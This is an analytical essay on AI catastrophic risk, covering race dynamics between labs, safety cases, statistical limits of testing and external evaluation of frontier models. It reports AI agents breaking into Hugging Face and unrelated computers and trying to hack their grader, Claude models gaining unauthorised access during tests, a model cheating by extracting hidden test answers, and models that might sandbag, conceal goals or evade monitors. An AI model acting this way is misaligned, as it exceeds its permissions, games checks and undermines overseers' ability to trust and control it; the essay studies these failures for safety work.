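| Three rivals, no careful developer | 5% | 14.3% |
| The careful developer joins and nothing else changes | 5% | 15.1% |
| It joins and the rivals copy its practices | 4% | 12.4% |
| It joins and competition makes the rivals less careful | 5.5% | 16.5% |
| It takes the place of one rival | 5% (two rivals) | 10.7% |

The careful developer is at least four times safer than each rival in every row where it appears, but its presence can raise or lower the total risk. It lowers the total only if it brings each rival's risk below about 4.7%. That is a cut of just 6%, so a modest amount of copying by rivals would be enough. If the careful developer's own risk were 3%, each rival's risk would have to fall to about 4%, a cut of almost a fifth.

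Copying and competition can also happen together. If copying cuts each rival's risk by a fifth and competition then raises it by a tenth, each rival has a risk of 4.4% and the total is 13.5%, still lower than without the careful developer. If competition raises it by a quarter instead, the two effects cancel and the total returns to 15.1%. Someone who has observed only the copying cannot know which case applies.

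Even the good outcomes are far from safe. A total of 12.4% is more than 1,200 times the illustrative threshold of 1 in 10,000 from section 1. If the careful developer influenced all three rivals to become as safe as it is, the total would still be 3.9%, almost 400 times the threshold. Four equally safe developers would each need a risk of no more than about 1 in 40,000 for the total to meet the threshold. The counterfactual claim can therefore be true by a wide margin even when total risk is hundreds of times too high for the absolute claim to be true.

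### If only the first superintelligence matters

The formula assumes that each developer's AI could cause a catastrophe separately. Some researchers think instead that the first superintelligent system will settle the outcome, because whoever builds it, or the system itself, will become too powerful for anyone to challenge. If they are right, a careful developer can lower the total risk even if nobody copies it. Suppose three developers are equally likely to win the race, and each has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The total risk is 5%, because only one of them can win. If a developer with a 1% risk joins with an equal chance of winning, the total risk falls to 4%.

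That calculation still takes the rivals' level of care as fixed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman dropped this assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

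A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's best choice is:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60%.

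A newcomer's effect on risk depends on how its capability compares with that of the existing teams. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with an enmity of 1. A newcomer at 0.5 halves the leader's lead and raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 90%. A newcomer at 1.0 would lead by 0.4, which lowers the chance to 60%. If we don't know the newcomer's capability, we should expect it to raise the risk. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 80% with four.

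In the model, a large lead lets a company take more precautions, which gives some support to Amodei's view that a careful company should be at the front. The model also shows why a close second place could be dangerous. But it leaves out most of what the race to the top relies on. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, that no team can reduce that delay for others by publishing a better method, and that no customer, recruit or government rewards safety. It also assumes that every team is equally willing to take risks. The model therefore shows how badly a race could go if the missing forces turned out to be weak, but not that the race to the top fails.

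### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought the counterfactual claim to a large audience. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". However, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

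Coxon also wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks well but were "locked in a race" (Fortune, 2026). So he accepted part of the relative claim but denied that it made Anthropic's conduct responsible. Stanciuc explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work real but inadequate under the pressure of that race, and thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to build superintelligence.

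Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with Coxon (section 5) and put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he rated the risk from current models as low. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Hubinger's two estimates are compatible because one covers models that already exist and the other covers everything the industry might build in ten years. His low estimate for current models is close to Anthropic's official assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of its internal reviewers.

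A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, roughly a million times the limit Stuart Russell proposed for extinction risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and that researchers sometimes use a figure like 10% to express great uncertainty. Even so, the estimate would have to be about a million times too high for the risk to meet Russell's limit.

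To judge whether Anthropic has made the world safer, we would need to compare Hubinger's figure with an estimate of the risk in a world without the company. If that risk were 12%, Anthropic would have prevented a sixth of it. If it were 8%, Anthropic would have increased the risk. In both cases 10% would be far too high, so people who disagree about whether Anthropic has helped can still agree that the industry is not safe enough.

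### How the Hugging Face incident changed Amodei's case

A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

In Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked computers that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei was concerned that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could do far more harm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet,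 a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That forecast is Amodei's judgement, and he does not calculate a probability for it. But he is right that a small loss in one incident is weak evidence that the next will be small, because more capable agents can do more damage.

Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. He did not use the incident to argue that Anthropic was safer than OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that the two companies announced their incidents about a week apart, and that both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

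The incident is mixed evidence for the race to the top. Five years of Anthropic's example had not prevented a serious failure at its closest rival or lesser ones at Anthropic itself, though nobody knows how many more there would have been without it. The incident may also have made it easier for companies to agree to slow down. According to CTech, Coxon wrote that "warning shots" like this one had made such agreements between American companies more viable, but he doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race.

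Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Their response is some evidence that a leading company can influence its rivals, although approving of a proposal is much easier than carrying it out. Karpf objects that the AI industry should not police itself, least of all through the head of a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public.

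### How long a pause Anthropic would accept alone

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. In November he suggested a law requiring companies to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic would meanwhile voluntarily adopt a 14-day wait as an experiment.

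Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much time the voluntary version would add. If AI is six model generations away from the point where people can no longer stop it, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, or less than three months. Six generations is an assumption, and Häggström thinks it may be far too many. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to what Amodei said would help.

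The short wait might still lead other companies to adopt one, as one would expect in a race to the top. But until they do, it provides only a small part of the time that Amodei considers valuable. Häggström objects that Anthropic makes the longer wait depend on what its competitors do. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others are doing. Amodei argues that a complete stop would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

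### Nathan Calvin's nine criticisms

Amodei's list of nine costly decisions was a reply to nine complaints from Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Four were about Anthropic's efforts to advance quickly. It had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and reported that Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks. Two more were that Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy and that its separate compliance framework had no binding rules for models used inside the company.

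The remaining three concerned what Anthropic told the public and lawmakers. The company had sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, blaming a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also circulated a draft bill that would have overridden important parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

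According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that the first four items were ordinary business and predated the call for slower progress. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three matters better. He also argued that the forces behind the race to the top are much stronger when Anthropic is at the frontier, and that much of what Calvin criticised therefore followed from its basic strategy.

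That reply explains why Anthropic spends so much on computing power, but it doesn't show that the spending lowers total risk. Chips, data centres and automated research speed up the field whether or not they count as ordinary business. Amodei has a stronger point when he says that critics should look at the whole record. But the two lists can't simply offset each other, because the harm from one decision that accelerated a company's rivals could outweigh the benefit of nine sacrifices for safety.

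Amodei's best example also reveals a conflict within the strategy. By holding back Mythos, Anthropic showed that it would give up part of its lead for safety. But if its influence over rivals depends on being ahead, it loses some of that influence each time it does this, which gives it a continuing reason to give up less the next time.

### Whether careful people should stop

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice raises the same counterfactual problem as Anthropic's strategy. If the careful company in the four-developer example lost its best safety researchers and its own risk rose from 1% to 2%, total risk would rise from 15.1% to 16.0%. To offset this, the departures would have to reduce each rival's risk from 5% to about 4.7%,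 perhaps by persuading governments to act. Coxon's resignation reached over 100 million people, so this is possible, but measuring the influence of those who leave is no easier than measuring the influence of those who stay.

The writer Scott Alexander opposes the strategy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, which he calls SURA. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander wants a global pause but thinks governments probably won't agree to one. The world would then depend on companies that take alignment seriously, and persuading those companies to stop would leave the race to the others.

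Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause would be best and may well not happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he places the burden of proof on the builders, because people need a very good reason to keep working on something that might kill everyone. He thinks resignations and public warnings can help bring about a pause, and in moderation probably also improve the odds if there is none. He says of Anthropic that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still be insufficient. Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks alignment is difficult but achievable with the company's methods, and much worse to someone who thinks those methods can't achieve it.

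Besides racing or stopping for good, a leading company could pause conditionally, an option often left out of the debate. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes how the company could announce that it had stopped research on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its pause didn't lead others to pause. The company would lose some of its lead but would not let its rivals lead permanently. Irving acknowledges that it would have to rely on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions when deciding whether to resume. Still, a company that claims to have chosen the least bad option needs to have considered a conditional pause.

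### The least bad option and permission to impose a risk

Suppose Anthropic's counterfactual claim is true, and no available alternative would leave total risk lower. That would give its founders a strong reason to carry on, but it would not by itself entitle them to expose everyone else to the risk. Even if a doctor knows that a patient who refuses an experimental drug will buy a more dangerous one from a quack, the doctor still needs the patient's consent.

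One reply is that people would consent if they understood the situation, because the company's presence makes them safer. Hypothetical consent can be enough in an emergency. For example, firefighters may destroy one house to save a street when there is no time to find the owner. But firefighters act under public authority, and Anthropic has had more than five years to ask for consent. The reply also depends on people actually being safer than they would be without the company, and the company making that judgment stands to earn a great deal of money if it continues.

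Letting developers judge their own safety is a particular problem when several of them reason alike. Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), objects to letting the "good guys" race ahead because people on every side of a conflict tend to believe that they are the good guys. Suppose four developers each estimate their own risk at 1% and everyone else's at 5%. Each concludes that it should join the race to improve the odds. If all four are really at 5%, the total risk is 18.5%, even though each followed the rule that careful developers may proceed. A workable rule therefore needs someone other than the developers to decide who is careful.

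Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and in November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. A legislature could decide that a 12.4% risk with Anthropic is better than a 14.3% risk without it, and license the company on those grounds. That would be permission that no company can give itself, provided the public could also refuse. Because a government that can hardly ever block a system has little power to refuse, Calvin's complaint about the draft bill is more serious than a dispute over wording.

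## Showing that a system is safe enough

To license an AI developer based on evidence, a legislature would need to know whether the developer's residual risk, R, was below the acceptable-risk threshold, T. This is harder to show than that one system is safer than another. Human drivers crash often enough for Waymo to show that its cars crash less, but a system that meets a strict limit should almost never fail during testing, so testers have to estimate its failure rate without having seen a failure.

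### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run it n times without a failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

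Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. It may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. If testers see one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so they need almost 60% more runs to support the same claim.

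Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Waymo's fleet has now driven nearly 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there were no deaths and the software performed equally well throughout.

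Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is much harder to demonstrate. It would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, which is about 342,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand.

AI developers can run tests quickly, but their models also get heavy use. If a model passes 100,000 test runs without a harmful failure, its failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At a billion uses a day, that would mean 30,000 failures a day. To show that the model fails at most once a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean runs.

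Even those figures assume that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use and that graders notice every failure. If the 100,000 runs are reworded versions of 500 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 500 independent runs, which would raise the limit to 0.6%. If graders miss half of all failures, the limit doubles.

The choice of what to count can matter even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, or about one case per 47,000 transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts the search had missed, which Anthropic discovered only while gathering material for METR,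 a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four cases in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, some 2,500 times lower than the earlier rate. But the first stage of the search had found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of those transcripts. Adding hundreds of millions of runs in which a model has no chance to do harm lowers the rate without making the model safer.

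### Why more testing rarely closes the gap

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, examined the alternatives to very long tests. One was to have separate teams each write a version of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions failed independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But engineers would have to show that the failures were independent, and joint failures are so rare that observing enough of them would take as long as testing the whole system.

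A 1986 experiment had already provided evidence against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million cases each, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a system should believe after watching it run for t hours without failing. On a simple version of their model, the chance that it survives another s hours is:

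t / (t + s)

A system that has run for a year without failure has only a 50% chance of running another year without one. To have a 99% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, it would first need to run for 99,000 hours without failure.

Prior evidence can improve on this. Suppose engineers who have studied a design think there is a 90% chance that it has no dangerous fault and a 10% chance that it has one that causes a failure in every 10,000 uses. After 30,000 runs without a failure, the chance that the fault exists drops to about 0.6%. But if the fault would cause only one failure in 10 million uses, the same runs would leave its probability at almost exactly 10%. At a billion uses a day, that fault would cause 100 failures a day. Testing is good at ruling out common failures, but confidence about rare ones has to come mostly from what engineers know about the design, and for ordinary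 machines they know a great deal.

### How aviation and nuclear power argue beyond testing

Nobody has tested a whole reactor for ten thousand years, but engineers have watched thousands of pumps and valves for decades. They can measure how often each type of part fails, then use a diagram called a fault tree to calculate how often those failures would combine to cause an accident. They add the probabilities of two failures if either one would cause the accident, and multiply them if both have to happen and are independent.

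Redundancy relies on that multiplication, so it helps less when failures share a cause. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of failures come from something that disables both, such as contaminated fluid, the aircraft loses both pumps about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems.

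Software has no wear rate to measure, so the aviation standard DO-178C sets development objectives instead of requiring a failure probability. Developers of the most critical software must meet 71 objectives, on matters such as how they trace code to requirements and how thoroughly they test it, and someone other than the author must verify 30 of them. The standard takes this approach partly because of the problem that Butler and Finelli described. Meeting the objectives is evidence of careful work, but inferring a failure rate of one in a billion from careful work relies on experience with earlier aircraft.

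Both industries also keep collecting evidence after approval. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates how close each serious incident came to damaging a reactor core. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid. Nobody was hurt, and a count of accidents would not have included it, but the Commission later estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, or 60 times its benchmark for a whole year.

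### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of these methods depend on assumptions, and one wrong assumption can invalidate the result. The 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pitching up too steeply, and it used only one sensor at a time. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which allowed it to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" rating would have limited it to once in a billion flight hours and ruled out dependence on a single sensor.

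The milder rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. Boeing had tested an unintended activation in a simulator, but the National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the test did not reproduce the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a 2020 report by a US House committee found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

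Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix, but it let the fleet keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on one.

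Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg give a way to allow for such errors in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If q is the chance that a safety argument is wrong, r is the risk if it is right and s is the risk if it is wrong, then:

R = (1 − q) × r + q × s

Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion per hour, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 100,000 per hour. The total risk is then about 11 in a billion per hour, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Below a certain point, reducing the calculated risk makes hardly any difference, and the only way to lower the total risk much further is to make the safety argument itself more reliable.

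### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case sets out the whole argument so that other people can check it for mistakes. British regulators began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

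A safety case starts with a claim that specifies the system, its use and the limit it must meet. For example, a developer might claim that offering an AI model through its own servers for six months carries less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill 50 or more people. The developer divides the claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence and states its assumptions. A good case also lists the discoveries that would invalidate it, because the conclusion applies only while the assumptions hold.

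A safety case does not guarantee honest reasoning. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They left many hazards unresolved and missed the one that probably caused the fire. A developer that has already decided to release a model could easily make the same mistake of assuming that it is safe.

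### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, classifies arguments that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to try. The table shows how each argument can fail.

| Argument | The model changes | The model recognises a test | An adversary gets involved |
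|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | New training or tools add abilities that nobody tested | It does badly on purpose and seems less capable | Attackers draw out abilities that testers missed |
| Safeguards | A stronger model gets past barriers built for a weaker one | It leaves the barriers alone until the test is over | Attackers keep trying and share what works |
| Trustworthiness | New training alters how it behaves | It behaves well only when it expects scrutiny | Someone tampers with its training data |

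The simplest argument is that a system is unable to cause unacceptable harm, but this becomes harder for developers to argue as models improve. When METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

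It is unclear how to score such a run. The model did not solve the task as intended, so counting the run as a success overstates its skill at ordinary programming. But getting at hidden code is itself a dangerous ability, so counting the run as a failure could make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. When a model passes almost all of a test, the result can show that the model has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it the model has gone.

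Safety arguments based on safeguards usually rely on several layers of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes that contain models during research, close monitoring when staff use them, and protection against misuse after release. If three independent layers each stop 99% of dangerous attempts, only one attempt in a million gets through. But if one attempt in a thousand uses a trick that defeats all three layers, about a thousand times as many get through.

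By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A low failure rate on random requests is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand a determined attacker. The developer also has to show that its safeguards are switched on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures, notes that for eleven months Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Tests of how well a classifier works would not reveal that some traffic bypasses it.

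The argument from trustworthiness requires evidence about what a model would do when nobody is checking. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied partly on experience from the extensive use of earlier models, which had a similar training process. It believed those models could not have hidden dangerous goals reliably across so much use, so someone would probably have noticed any such goals. But Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before, because the jump in ability from the previous model was unusually large. It also acknowledged that a model could in principle behave well for months after release to avoid the risk of getting caught.

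Anthropic had also tried to create misaligned models deliberately. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a model with coherent or subtle bad aims. This suggests that such aims do not arise from just any mistake. However, the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases that cover training as well as release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions, and OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind can continue. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

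The most useful parts of the guidelines are about disagreement. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, explains that someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for holes in it, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert from the monitoring system in time. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its models do and a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery undermines the case.

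These rules address the weakness that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case, since at least one person has the job of doubting the conclusion. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. A veto also protects the public only if its holder knows what level of risk should trigger it.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone further in publishing its reasoning. After a pilot by Bowman and colleagues in October 2025, it made regular risk reports part of its policy. The April report divides the risk from misalignment into two parts:

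risk = chance that the model attempts something harmful × chance that the attempt succeeds

Anthropic estimates the first part from training records and behavioural tests, and the second from its monitoring and security. It applies both estimates to six routes to disaster, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting flaws in code, corrupting the training data of its successors or copying itself to outside computers. If each part is 1 in 100, multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000. But the parts may not be independent, because a model skilled enough to recognise a good opportunity would make most of its attempts when they were likely to succeed.

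The report describes errors that Anthropic found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and states that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It also concentrates on actions that could make later disasters much more likely, for example by raising their likelihood by 50% or more. This is a relative measure, so the amount of risk added depends on the starting level.

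Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, which makes the argument much easier to criticise. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four smaller claims support it, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and alignment tests. Anthropic uses the rating "unlikely" in two of these four claims and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

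Several moderately good pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 20% before anyone looks, and each of the four pieces of evidence divides the odds by three. If the pieces are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If all four depend on the assumption that a misaligned model would have given itself away, they count as little more than one piece, and the chance is still about 8%. The evidence from earlier models depends on an assumption like this, which means that much of the case depends on Anthropic's separate claim that its models are probably bad at concealment. The first limitation the report lists is that the models may be better at concealment than the company believes.

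The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well find errors in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR has done for several of Anthropic's reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The risk could still have been very low, but readers could not establish that from Anthropic's argument.

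In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's section on misalignment for METR. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's account, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers can hold both views if they have their own reasons to think the risk is low, but the absolute claim then rests on their judgement as well as on the published argument.

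METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. It used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could test the report's reasoning but not check the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

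METR had much better access for two documents it published on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers another part of the August report and agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. However, METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. If METR is right, a warning meant to prompt stronger precautions could have gone unheeded even though the conclusion about risk was correct.

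The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), illustrates a problem with relying on confidential evidence. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But outsiders cannot check those conclusions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

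### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company developing it long before customers see it, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. METR (2026) also prefers regular assessments of a whole company to reviews of single models at release.

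According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic also provided company computers and a place to work, and it cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

OpenAI followed a month later with narrower projects, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its partners are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire,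 which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions are close to the ones that an argument from trustworthiness would have to answer.

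The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may redact confidential information but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that affects its conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but points out that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. That would leave the absolute claim unsupported, though not shown to be false. A company that restricts access should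 not be able to present an inconclusive result as reassurance.

Better access also does not solve the scientific problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could find true or false. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on tests. Accountants can audit a company's books in private because their profession agreed long ago on how to keep them. Cotra wants AI companies to make their evidence public so that researchers can develop standards by arguing over it.

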